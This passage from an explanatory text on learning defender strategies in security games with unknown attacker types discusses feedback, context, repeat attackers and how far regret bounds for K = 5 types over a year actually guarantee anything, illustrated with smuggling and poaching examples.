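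The agency can detect the mistake from its observations. At p = 3/4 every attack is on B, which suggests that all the smugglers are type 2, but at p = 1/4 every attack is on A, which suggests that they are all type 1. If estimates from different commitments disagree by more than chance allows, either the list is wrong or the population has changed. The agency then needs a method for unknown payoffs, which can take far longer.

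The choice of algorithm also depends on whether the agency can identify a follower's type after the attack. Airport police who stop a car with a weapon in it can question the driver. Rangers who find a snare usually don't know who set it, and in the first month of trials at Srepok, rangers saw three groups of poachers but caught none. An agency that sees only actions needs one of the bandit algorithms, and if it misses some attacks, it also needs an estimate of how many it misses.

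The agency should then check whether the context predicts the attacker's type. If it has identified past attackers, it can compare how common each type was across seasons, times of day and other conditions. If the proportions differ, it needs a separate algorithm for each context or, when there are many contexts, an assumption about the rule that connects contexts to types.

It also matters whether the same followers return. A terrorist who makes a single attack on an airport gains nothing later by misleading the police about his preferences. A poacher who sets snares every month could gain by imitating another type, but if hundreds of poachers use a park, each has little influence on the rangers' estimates. A single organised gang or a persistent intruder in a computer network has much more reason to deceive the defending agency. Against such followers, the agency should react with a delay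 or announce in advance how it will respond to each type.

Finally, the agency should calculate whether the guarantee means anything over the time it has. Take K = 5 types, one follower a day for a year, and losses between 0 and 1. The best-known bound for random types with type feedback then gives, with constants omitted,

K√(T log T) = 5 × √(365 × 5.90) ≈ 232.

No algorithm can have regret above 365, so the bound is 64% of the worst possible result. It allows an average regret of 0.64 a day. If the omitted constant is above 1.57, the bound exceeds 365 and guarantees nothing. The other bounds for games with contexts give these values:

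| Contexts | Types | Feedback | Expression | Value for K = 5 and T = 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial | random | type | K√(T log T) | 232 |
| random | adversarial | type | √(KT log T) + K | 109 |
| adversarial | random | action | K√T log T | 564 |
| random | adversarial | action | K^2.5 √T log T | 6,301 |

Both values for action feedback are above 365, so those guarantees give no useful bound for the first year. The value for adversarial types in the second row is lower than the first row's because the analysis behind the first row is looser, not because adversarial types are easier to learn. The sharper calculation in the section on random types gives 2√(KT), or about 85, which is 0.23 a day with all constants included. To bring that down to 0.1 a day, the agency would need 2,000 days, or five and a half years. With K√(T log T), it would need about 25,000 days, or 69 years.

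Actual regret can be much smaller than any of these bounds, as it was for the inspector who only counted smugglers. An operator should therefore simulate the algorithm on her own game, with several plausible mixtures of types and at least one population that changes halfway through.

She should also count rounds correctly, because a day without an attacker teaches her little about the types. The Los Angeles police listed seven weapons finds at checkpoints in January 2009. At that rate, a year would bring 84 observations, which is less than the 96 that K√(T log T) gives for T = 84. In a park, rangers may meet many poachers between plans, but Xu and colleagues write that they make new patrol plans only about every three months. Three years of data would therefore cover at most about 12 commitments.
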